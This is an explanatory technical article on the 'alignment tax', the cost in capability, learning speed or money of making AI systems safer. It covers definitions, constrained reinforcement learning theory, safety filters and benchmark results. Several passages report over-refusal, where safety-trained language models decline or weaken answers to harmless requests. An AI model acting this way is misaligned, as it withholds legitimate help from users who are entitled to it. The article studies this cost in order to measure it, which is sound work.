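# Measuring the alignment tax: what safety constraints cost in learning speed and capability, and whether the cost weakens safeguards

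## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up in performance, learning speed, money or time by making an AI system safer, relative to a stated less safe baseline. Aligning a system means getting it to do what its developers and users intend without causing harm. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, says the word "tax" can mislead because researchers use it for developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as for money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system, and so has no reason to release an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. The tax can also be negative, because the safer system sometimes performs better or learns faster. This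 is called an alignment bonus.

The size of the tax matters because developers compete. If the tax is large, customers may move to a rival that skips safety measures, and the developer then has a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

### Where the term comes from

Concern about this cost predates the term "alignment tax". In 2017 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Aligning adds time* that a responsible project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that cut every possible corner, even if both had the same ideas and computers. He reasoned by analogy with space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment, which all take far longer to build than versions that may fail. His claim was a forecast about advanced systems that nobody had built, and it was not based on measurements.

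Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, crediting Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a possible tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He distinguished paying the tax from reducing it. Paying it means persuading developers to accept the tax, or helping them coordinate so that nobody gains by refusing. Reducing it means doing technical work to make existing algorithms easier to align, or to advance those that already are. A reader's summary beneath Christiano's post on the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, counts part of AI policy as paying the tax, since better coordination makes it easier for developers to take on the extra technical work.

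Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the idea testable in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their concern was that aligned models may perform worse than raw or unaligned ones, so they ran the same tests with and without a prompt that showed a polite and helpful assistant. They wrote of "taxes/bonuses", which was accurate because the prompt hurt small models at coding and helped large ones. A few months later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI argued that the tax matters commercially because developers might never adopt a technique with a high one.

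Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax exists when an aligned model scores lower on some capability than an unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of GPT-3's development budget. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time of the post OpenAI could do the same in three by reusing code and data. These costs can change independently. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the complexity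 of implementing a technique as part of the tax, along with lost capability, because developers might not adopt a method that doesn't fit their existing pipeline, even if it scores well.

All of these definitions describe the tax at one moment. In October 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that it can vary with the level of capability. Engineers can solve some safety problems once and apply the solution cheaply from then on, as with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Other problems, like computer security, require new spending as the technology advances. For AI, the required share of spending might rise to a peak and then fall. Cotton-Barratt was asking how much spending adequate safety would require, whereas an experiment normally measures the tax from one technique on one system. A low tax from that technique does not imply that adequate safety would require little spending.

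### How developers build safety into training

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is its total reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

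The obvious way to add safety is to deduct points for accidents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains why this rarely guarantees anything: an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. The environment issues a safety cost alongside the reward, and the agent must maximise its return while the expected safety cost stays within a cost budget. With π for the policy, J for expected return, J_c for expected safety cost per episode and B for the budget, the problem is:

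$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B$$

The budget limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial controller that must keep a temperature below a maximum, and notes that the CMDP limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not forbid any single violation. Suppose each step above the maximum costs 1 and the budget is 2 per episode. A controller that lets the temperature exceed the maximum for 20 steps in every tenth episode, and never in the others, stays within budget because its average cost is 2.

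A safety filter instead checks each action the agent proposes and replaces those that would lead to failure. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that converts the remaining budget into a limit on the next action's cost. Budgets and filters both restrict the agent's options, so it may earn less reward in the end or need more trials to learn what works within the limits.

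Language models usually acquire their safeguards after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual remedies. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

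Safety training is the part of this process that makes the model refuse or avoid harmful outputs. It usually works through the choice of examples and preferences, with no separate limit on harm, so it is closer to deducting points for a collision than to a CMDP. Its best-known side effect is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

### Two formulas and two further costs

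The final-performance loss is the gap in score between the baseline and the constrained system once both have finished training. As a share of the baseline's final score S:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{safe}}}{S_{\text{base}}}$$

Language-model researchers mostly measure the alignment tax by simple subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterward. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes that usage as informal and proposes a definition based on the angle between safety and capability in the model's representations.

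The sample ratio measures learning speed. If N(s) is the number of training examples or environment steps a learner needs to reach score s, then:

$$\text{sample ratio at } s = \frac{N_{\text{safe}}(s)}{N_{\text{base}}(s)}$$

A constraint can slow learning much more than it lowers final performance. Suppose a baseline agent reaches 80 points after 1.0 million steps and ends at 100, while a constrained agent reaches 80 after 1.5 million steps and ends at 95. The sample ratio is 1.5, and the final loss is 5%. Comparing only the final scores would miss the extra training steps, which matter on a physical robot, where each step costs money.

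Both numbers depend on choices that researchers sometimes leave unstated. The sample ratio depends on the target score. It is 1.5 at 80 points but has no finite value at 98, because the constrained agent never reaches that score. The final loss assumes that both agents have stopped improving, so an experimenter who ends training too early will record slow learning as lost capability. The percentage loss also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every episode's score would make the same five-point gap a 2.5% loss, without changing how either agent behaves. Percentages from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

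Neither formula measures computing overhead or delay. Overhead is the extra computation per training step or per answer. It multiplies with the sample ratio, so if a filter doubles the computation per step, the constrained agent in the example needs three times the baseline's computation to reach 80 points. Delay is the added calendar time, which Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax. Much of it can come from collecting data and debugging, which step counts don't include.

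Leike also suggested converting lost performance into money. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when answering to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the extra answers, as in the two-answer case, makes it 30%. This measure is more appealing than benchmark points because a company knows what computation costs. It doesn't work when no number of retries recovers the lost score.

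A large percentage tax may hardly matter if it applies to a small base. In another of Leike's examples, alignment work that would otherwise cost 1% of a new system's development budget carries a 1,000% tax, which raises it to 11% of the budget. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), Ozzie Gooen suggests that developers could reserve expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much and handles 1% of otherwise equal tasks, the overall bill rises by 9%. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, which may be the harder problem.

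### The baseline decides the answer

Every measure so far subtracts or divides by a baseline, and researchers use quite different ones under the same name.

One common baseline is the pretrained model with no further training. The tax often looks negative against this baseline because pretrained models are awkward to use. The comparison mixes the gain from learning to follow instructions with any loss caused by the safeguards. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions. Even a careful formula can leave the baseline unclear. Sun and colleagues define theirs relative to the pretrained model, but run their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

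A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, is a much better baseline for isolating the effect of the safeguards, but outsiders seldom have access to one. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) instead used a copy of each safety-trained model with the internal direction that drives refusals edited out of its weights. This edit could damage the model in other ways, which would make the baseline too weak and the measured tax too small, so they also repeated the safety training from scratch on matched models.

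In reinforcement learning, the baseline may be a penalised learner, an agent that already loses points for accidents. Suppose that in the invented example such an agent ends at 97, not counting the deductions. The constrained agent then scores 2 points less than the penalised agent and 5 points less than the unconstrained one. The 2-point gap measures only what a strict constraint adds to the loss when a penalty is already in place, not the total loss from safety measures.

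Customers also compare rival products. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people took up the rivals. Leike treats the lost uses as a performance tax but warns that the products differed in other ways, so the gap in adoption is only a correlation. The rival product is still the relevant baseline for asking whether a tax pushes developers to weaken safeguards, because customers can switch to it. A laboratory comparison with a matched model gives a cleaner estimate, but customers may never see the difference it measures.

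### A loss means little without the safety it bought

A developer can reach a tax of zero by installing a safeguard that does nothing. In a CMDP, a high enough cost budget never restricts the agent, which then learns exactly as the baseline does and has just as many accidents. A 5% loss is worthwhile if it cuts collisions from 50 per thousand episodes to one, but not if it cuts them only to 45. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, therefore argues for measuring safety, usefulness and fit with people's preferences together, without assuming that usefulness must fall.

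Yoon and colleagues gave four models harmless questions that look sensitive, in English and five other languages, because ordinary benchmark questions rarely trigger a model's safeguards and so miss much of the harm the safeguards do. They measured cost by how often a language model judge found the unaligned copy's answer more helpful than the aligned model's. This captures losses that a count of refusals would miss, such as an answer that complies but leaves out useful detail, though it doesn't measure how much worse an answer is. They then plotted this cost against the safety gain, the drop in the rate of unsafe responses to prompts designed to break the safeguards.

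In some languages, Qwen3-32B's safeguards were failing to engage, so they added little safety and reduced helpfulness only slightly. Taken alone, the small loss of helpfulness could be mistaken for good calibration. Chinese allowed a fairer comparison with English because its safety gain was nearly as large. Yoon and colleagues found that in most of the models, Chinese speakers lost more helpfulness than English speakers for similar protection.

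## Theory on when a safety constraint must slow learning

An experiment that finds an alignment tax cannot show by itself whether a better method would have avoided it. Theory can settle this for simplified problems, by working out the best performance any safe system could achieve and how much data any learner would need to reach it. Most of the firm results concern constrained Markov decision processes and safety filters. A theory for language models also exists, but it rests on stronger assumptions and nobody has tested it.

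### What a cost budget takes from the final return

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses at every step between a fast action, which earns a reward of 1 and has a safety cost of 1, and a slow action, which earns 0.6 and has no safety cost. Without a constraint, the robot always moves fast and earns 1 per step. If its average safety cost is limited to 0.25 per step, the best it can do is move fast a quarter of the time, which earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70 per step. The final-performance loss is 30%, and no algorithm can reduce it, because it comes from the limit itself.

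Loosening the budget by 0.01 would let the robot replace one slow step in a hundred with a fast one, and each replacement earns an extra 0.4. The shadow price, which is the extra return from loosening the budget by one unit, is therefore 0.4. It stays at 0.4 until the budget reaches 1, after which extra budget adds no return because the robot already moves fast all the time. With more actions to choose from, the shadow price usually falls in stages as the budget loosens, because a sensible agent uses a small budget where each unit of safety cost gains the most reward. Tightening a lax budget therefore tends to reduce return only slightly at first, but more as the budget becomes strict.

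The shadow price also shows why deducting a fixed number of points for accidents works badly. If the deduction per unit of safety cost is below 0.4, the fast action is still worth more than 0.6 and the robot always takes it. If the deduction is above 0.4, the robot always moves slowly and earns 0.6, less than the budget permits. At exactly 0.4 the two actions tie, and the robot has no reason to mix them in the right proportion. Many CMDP algorithms therefore adjust the deduction during training. They raise it when the estimated safety cost is over budget, lower it when under, and average the resulting policies.

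### How many episodes strict compliance adds

Unlike the robot in this example, which knew the consequences of its actions, a learning agent has to discover them. Errors in its estimates matter more if it must stay strictly within budget. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many episodes are enough. Their setting has S states and A actions, both finite. Each episode lasts H steps, and the reward and safety cost of a step each lie between 0 and 1, so neither total can exceed H. The agent knows the reward and safety cost of each action in each state, but not the probability that the action leads to each possible next state.

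The permitted error ε is how far the learned policy's expected return may fall below the best expected return achievable within the cost budget. The Slater constant ζ is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest possible policy. If the budget is 30 per episode and the safest policy's expected cost is 20, then ζ is 10.

If the returned policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, the number of episodes that suffices is about

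$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where "about" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. This matches the known minimum for learning with no constraint at all, so in the worst case a constraint with a little tolerance adds nothing. If the returned policy may not exceed the budget at all, the number rises to about

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

Dividing this by the previous expression cancels S, A, ε and three powers of H, and leaves the price of strict compliance:

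$$\frac{H^2}{\zeta^2}$$

With episodes of 100 steps, strict compliance multiplies the number of episodes needed by 4 when the Slater constant is 50, and by 100 when it is 10. The multiplier falls to 1 only when the Slater constant equals the episode length, which requires a budget of 100 and a safest policy with zero cost. A budget of 100 never restricts the agent, because no episode's cost can exceed 100.

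The agent needs extra data because its cost estimates are imprecise, and it must therefore aim below the budget by some margin Δ. Liu and colleagues bound the return lost to this margin by considering a mixture of two policies. The mixture uses the best policy within the real budget but switches to the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which puts the expected cost at least Δ below the budget. The safest policy might earn nothing where the best one earns H, so the return falls by at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss to at most ε/2, the agent sets the margin to ζε/(2H), and it must then estimate costs to within that margin.

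With H = 100, ζ = 10 and ε = 5, the margin is 0.25. An agent that may overshoot the budget by 5 can tolerate estimation errors of about 2.5, ten times the margin. Making an estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as much data, so the ratio is 100.

The same argument shows when the formula overestimates the data needed. If the warehouse robot's episodes last 100 steps, its budget and Slater constant are both 25, and the formula multiplies the number of episodes it needs by 16. The formula allows for a safest policy that earns nothing, but the robot earns 60 by moving slowly throughout, only 10 less than the 70 it can earn within budget. A margin of 2.5 would reduce its return by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, well inside a permitted error of 5. It could therefore learn to comply strictly from roughly as much data as an agent that is allowed to overshoot. Strict compliance takes a lot of data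 to learn when there is little room in the budget and the safest policy also earns a poor return.

### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra episodes

The distinction between tolerant and strict compliance goes back to Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They gave the learner a simulator that could sample the outcome of any action in any state. Their tasks had no fixed end, and future rewards were discounted by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1−γ) replaced H. They found the same pattern, with strict compliance multiplying the number of samples needed by 1/((1−γ)²ζ²).

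Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Their proof uses a family of nearly identical problems that differ only in how likely one action is to keep the agent in its current state. A learner that confuses two of them may wrongly conclude that the best policy exceeds the budget, and settle for a much worse one. Telling them apart takes as much data as the strict bound, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Agents that have no simulator and must play whole episodes can't need less data, because a simulator can always generate episodes.

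The gap doesn't depend on fixed-length episodes either. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studied tasks that run forever and count only the long-run average reward. Strict compliance multiplied the data needed by 1/ζ², where ζ is now the room in the budget per step. Room of 0.1 per step gives a factor of 100, the same as room of 10 in a 100-step episode.

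Real systems usually face several limits at once, such as one on collisions and another on energy use. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves that, with d limits, its algorithm needs data in proportion to d if small violations are acceptable and to d³ if they are not. Going from one limit to ten would multiply the strict requirement by 1,000. These requirements may reflect the algorithm more than the problem, because the paper does not prove that every algorithm needs this much data. It also cites an earlier method that allows small violations and whose data needs grow only with the logarithm of d, although they grow faster with the number of states.

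### What the episode bounds leave out

The bounds behind the factors of 4 and 100 describe the hardest problem with a given S, A, H and ζ, and they omit constants that may differ between the tolerant and strict cases, so the factors are not forecasts for any particular agent. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and a permitted error of 5, the tolerant bound is 400 million episodes before any constants. Practical agents need far fewer because they generalise between similar states. An agent that sees through a camera has practically unlimited states, so the formula gives no useful estimate for it.

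The theoretical ratio compares how many episodes each learner needs to get close to its own best return, which is 0.70 per step for the constrained robot and 1 for the unconstrained one. It therefore also differs from the sample ratio an experimenter would measure when both learners must reach the same score.

A more serious limitation is that strict compliance applies only to the policy the algorithm returns, not to each training episode. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried so that it will explore them, and early episodes can therefore exceed the budget. The returned policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training, and only the average over that mixture has to stay within budget. Single episodes under the returned policy can still go far over it, as in any CMDP. That may be acceptable when the cost is wear on a motor,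 but not when it is collisions with people.

### Safety filters and the best safe policy

A safety filter suits harms that must never happen, because it checks every action. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a filter that intervenes only when necessary does not lower an agent's final return compared with the best policy that is always safe. Engineers have often assumed that such filters hinder learning and lower final return.

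Some states are failures, such as a car touching a wall. In others, the agent has not yet failed but can no longer guarantee that it will avoid failure, as when a car is one metre from the wall at full speed. Removing both kinds leaves the largest set of states from which the agent can always avoid failure, whatever random events occur. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in this set. A least-restrictive filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

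Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment and call the result a filtered decision process. When the agent proposes an action a in state s, the filter carries out φ(s, a), which is either a itself or a safe replacement. The agent receives the reward and next state that follow from the action carried out. It needs no information about the filter. If it steers at the wall, for example, it observes only that the car brakes.

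This world is an ordinary decision process, so an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary decision processes will find it here too, provided that it still explores enough. What remains to prove is that the best policy here is as good as the best safe policy in the real environment. Let V(s) be the highest return available from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

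$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s, \varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}$$

Here r is the reward for the action carried out, s′ is the state that follows, and 𝔼 is the average over chance. The maximum is over every action the agent could propose. Because the filter passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, the agent is choosing from exactly the safe actions, and the equation is the same as the one for the best safe policy. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so the two returns are equal. The result requires the same filter to stay on after training, since the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe proposals on its own.

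An over-cautious filter violates the proof's assumption that the learner can carry out every safe action. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per delivery minus 1 for each minute, and a narrow but safe corridor gets it there in 2 minutes. If the filter demands more clearance than safety requires, it blocks the corridor and forces the robot to take a 5-minute route. The best return falls from 8 to 5. The robot remains safe and its learning still converges, but only to the best policy that the filter permits. If the only safe actions the filter blocked were ones that the best safe policy never uses, the best return would still be 8.

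Even a perfect filter can leave a large alignment tax when performance is compared with that of an unconstrained robot. If the warehouse robot's fast action were a failure, the filter would always substitute the slow one and the robot would earn 0.6 per step. That is the best safe return, so the loss is zero by the theorem's standard, but it is 40% less than an unconstrained robot would earn. Oh and colleagues write that their result corrects the belief that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. The theorem supports this only for losses caused by the filter itself, and forbidding profitable but dangerous actions still reduces performance.

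The theorem covers final return after unlimited training and leaves the speed of learning open. A filter might speed up learning by keeping the agent away from failures that teach it little about its task, but the proof does not cover how many samples the agent needs.

It also assumes that somebody has already built the perfect filter, which replaces a great deal of learning. A rule that failure must never happen resembles a CMDP with a budget of zero. Even the safest policy then leaves no slack in the budget, so the Slater constant is zero and the strict episode bound becomes infinite. An agent that begins with no knowledge cannot prove from a finite number of trials that an action will never cause a failure, whereas a perfect filter supplies that knowledge in advance.

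Such a filter is hard to build. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, so engineers have to train an approximation for larger problems. In their experiments, they trained the filter's fallback policy for two million steps, more than ten times the number allotted for training the agent on its task. A fair sample ratio should include these steps, although developers can divide them among many tasks if the environment and the definition of failure stay the same.

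### A geometric theory for language models

Ordinary safety training doesn't give a language model a cost budget or a perfect filter, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026, version 2), which defines the tax by an angle, instead analyzes the model's internal representations. At each layer, the model represents its input as a vector, a list of d numbers. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the vector in a certain direction makes the model more likely to refuse, for example. Some evidence supports this assumption for refusal.

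Let v be the direction that stands for safety, and c the direction in which a small movement raises some capability fastest. Both have length 1, and α is the angle between them. Safety training moves the model's vector by a distance of at most B. This limit comes from the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its original version, and it has nothing to do with the cost budget of a CMDP. The safety gain Δ_S is the distance moved along v, and the capability change Δ_C is the distance moved along c. Young proves that the largest safety gain for a given capability change is

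$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the projection of v onto the space that the capability directions span. The projection is the part of the safety direction that lies within that space. For a single capability, τ is cos²α. Setting the capability change to zero in the equation gives the largest safety gain that leaves capability untouched:

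$$\Delta_S = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

At an angle of 60 degrees, cos α is 0.5 and τ is 0.25. The zero-loss safety gain is then 0.87B, so a developer could get 87% of the greatest possible safety gain without changing capability. If this picture is right, moderate overlap between safety and capability does little harm, because training can move the model in a direction that mostly avoids the overlap.

### Why the tax rate needs a sign

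Young reads a tax rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. The equation gives the opposite result when α is zero. The safety and capability directions are then the same, τ is 1, and every gain in safety is an equal gain in capability. The trouble comes from squaring. An overlap of +0.5 and an overlap of −0.5 both give a rate of 0.25, but one produces an alignment bonus and the other a loss:

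| Angle between safety and capability | Overlap (cos α) | Tax rate τ | Zero-loss safety gain | Capability change at the greatest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |

The second version doesn't fix this. It contains a result that Young calls "negative tax", in which improving a capability also helps safety, but that result depends on which capability change the developer aims for. Young still defines τ as a square and still predicts that each capability will decline in proportion to its own squared overlap with safety. If coding has an overlap of +0.5 and translation has one of −0.3, Young's rates are 0.25 and 0.09, so Young predicts a larger decline in coding. But by Young's own definitions of gain and change, moving straight towards safety would improve coding and harm only translation.

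Squaring the overlap also makes small losses look smaller. An overlap of −0.1 gives a tax rate of 1%, but moving the full distance B towards safety lowers the capability by 0.1B. The tax rate is a better measure of how much safety a developer gives up by holding capability fixed, which here is about half a percent of the greatest possible safety gain. The unsquared overlap would better predict the change in each capability.

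Holding a capability fixed can't increase the best improvement available on two safety goals together, because it only removes options. Young argues that it makes joint improvement easier when the two goals overlap with the capability in opposite directions, as harmlessness and helpfulness may, but this result needs a correction similar to the previous one. If two goals are at right angles to each other and overlap with the capability by +0.5 and −0.5, fixing the capability raises Young's measure of the best equal improvement from 0.71 to 0.82. The measure rises because Young divides each gain by the largest gain still possible under the restriction, which has shrunk to 0.87 of its former size. The actual improvement is 0.71B in both cases.

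### What happens as models grow

The most useful part of the theory may be its prediction about size. Language models seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so even unrelated concepts have to overlap a little. Larger vectors leave more room to separate them. Young therefore splits the tax rate into an irreducible part τ₀, which comes from the tasks themselves, and a part that shrinks with size. If m capabilities have nothing to do with safety and their directions are random, each adds 1/d to the rate on average:

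$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m}{d}$$

With 100 unrelated capabilities and an irreducible part of 0.05, a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers has a rate of about 0.074. Making the vectors four times as long lowers the rate to about 0.056, and lengthening them further can't take it below 0.05. The rate doesn't fall if the number of unrelated capabilities grows as fast as the length of the vectors.

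Young expects the alignment tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to persist at any model size, since persuading and manipulating draw on the same skills, and medicines and poisons rely on the same chemistry. The tax on arithmetic and translation should disappear as models grow. To check this, researchers could measure the overlap for each task across a family of models of different sizes. If the overlap for a task keeps falling with size, a developer can expect the tax on that task to shrink without a new training method.

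The sign of an overlap also matters. A random direction is as likely to point towards safety as away from it, so under Young's own assumption, about half of the accidental overlaps should produce a small bonus. Their typical size is 1/√d, so quadrupling the number of dimensions, d, would halve the effect on each capability but cut Young's squared rate to a quarter. For some tasks, the irreducible part might also be a lasting bonus.

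The theory describes only small changes to a model and its average behaviour. Young acknowledges that large changes could rotate the safety and capability directions, and that protection against deliberate attacks probably reduces capability more than the theory suggests. The theory also does not model training steps, so it cannot predict whether safety training slows learning. Young shows that several earlier experiments fit the theory, including ones that confined safety training to directions with little effect on capability, but does not count them as evidence because many other theories would also fit them. A real test would measure the overlaps before safety training and compare them with the changes in score afterwards. With the signs restored, the theory would also have to predict which scores go up.

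## Benchmark experiments with constrained learning algorithms

A budget limits how much return an agent can earn, but an agent that learns by trial and error may fall well short of that limit. To measure the total loss of return, researchers train agents on simulated robots and video games, once with a constrained algorithm and once with an algorithm that ignores the safety constraint. The unconstrained algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects a batch of experience, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time.

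### How the algorithms enforce a budget

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its deduction for safety cost during training. It maximises J(π) − λJ_c(π) and updates the penalty weight λ after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - B)\right)$$

Here Ĵ_c is the measured cost per episode, B is the budget and η is a step size. With a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.02, a measured cost of 75 raises the weight by 1, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.2.

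The weight reacts late. It is still rising when the cost has fallen to 26, so it peaks just as the agent reaches the budget. The agent then becomes too cautious, the weight slowly declines, and the agent starts taking risks again. The PID variant, named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers common in industry, dampens these swings. If e is the measured cost minus the budget, it sets the weight to

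$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,e + K_I \sum e + K_D\,\Delta e\right)$$

The first term responds immediately to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The middle term adds up past errors, which is all the plain Lagrangian method does. The last term responds to the change in cost since the previous batch, so it raises the penalty while cost is still rising.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) uses recent episodes to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect return and cost, without carrying a penalty weight over from one batch to the next. It then picks the change with the highest predicted return among those that are predicted to stay within budget and lie inside a trust region, which limits how far the action probabilities may move in one update. If the agent is already over budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025),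 in *Embedding Safety into RL*, explain that CPO still tends to overshoot the budget, because its cost estimates are noisy and the budget affects the update only when the policy is close to the limit. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that PPO-Lagrangian is simpler than CPO and keeps to its limits better.

Many of these methods become unstable near the constraint limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) attribute poor training performance to this instability and propose a penalty that grows gradually as the agent approaches the limit. If they are right, part of the measured alignment tax comes from how the algorithm handles the limit rather than from the limit itself.

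### Rewards relative to PPO

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) set the pattern for later benchmarks, with three simulated robots, three tasks and a separate safety cost for touching hazards. The software it depended on lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt and extended it. They report results for 20 navigation tasks and 6 velocity tasks, with reward as a share of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the budget. Averaging their figures by type of task gives:

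| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian: reward (cost) | PID-Lagrangian: reward (cost) | CPO: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (6) | 0.55 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.36) | 0.54 (0.49) |
| Circle (5) | 0.81 (1.33) | 1.08 (1.85) | 1.06 (1.59) |
| Goal (5) | 0.29 (0.67) | 0.15 (1.31) | 0.65 (1.27) |
| Push (5) | 0.25 (0.42) | 0.00 (0.83) | 0.92 (0.41) |
| Button (5) | 0.06 (0.92) | −0.03 (0.81) | 0.06 (1.99) |

On the velocity tasks, where a robot earns reward for running but must stay below a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. On the button tasks, it lost nearly all the reward. A cost above 1 means that the agents exceeded the cost limit on average, so the high rewards on the circle tasks don't show that agents can meet the safety constraint without losing reward.

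Some constrained agents earned more reward than PPO while staying within the safety budget. When a simple rolling robot had to push a box, CPO earned 2.22 times PPO's reward and used 0.80 of the budget. An agent without the safety constraint could still follow any safe policy, so the best unconstrained policy must earn at least as much reward as the best safe one. PPO scored lower here because it had not found a good policy. CPO also builds on a different learning algorithm from PPO, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the constraint.

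The measured loss in reward also depends on how the algorithm is programmed. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the task of making a humanoid run below a speed limit. All three stayed within the same budget, but they earned 29%, 64% and 95% less reward than PPO.

### The same budget with a better algorithm

If one method earns more than another at the same budget, the difference between them can't be the price of the constraint. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, provide a good test. They built six tasks in the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the screen, and trained each method for 500 million steps. These are the rewards at the easiest level, with the final-performance loss relative to PPO:

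| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian (loss) | PID-Lagrangian (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without overloading | 9.68 | 7.51 (22%) | 8.99 (7%) |
| Collect items without touching lava | 51.64 | 42.40 (18%) | 45.23 (12%) |
| Collect medicine and avoid poison | 50.78 | 36.37 (28%) | 38.19 (25%) |
| Hit targets without harming bystanders | 78.61 | 29.09 (63%) | 43.27 (45%) |
| Descend a cave without falling | 243.42 | 147.24 (40%) | 231.53 (5%) |
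| Explode barrels without harming anyone | 29.67 | 21.49 (28%) | 26.51 (11%) |

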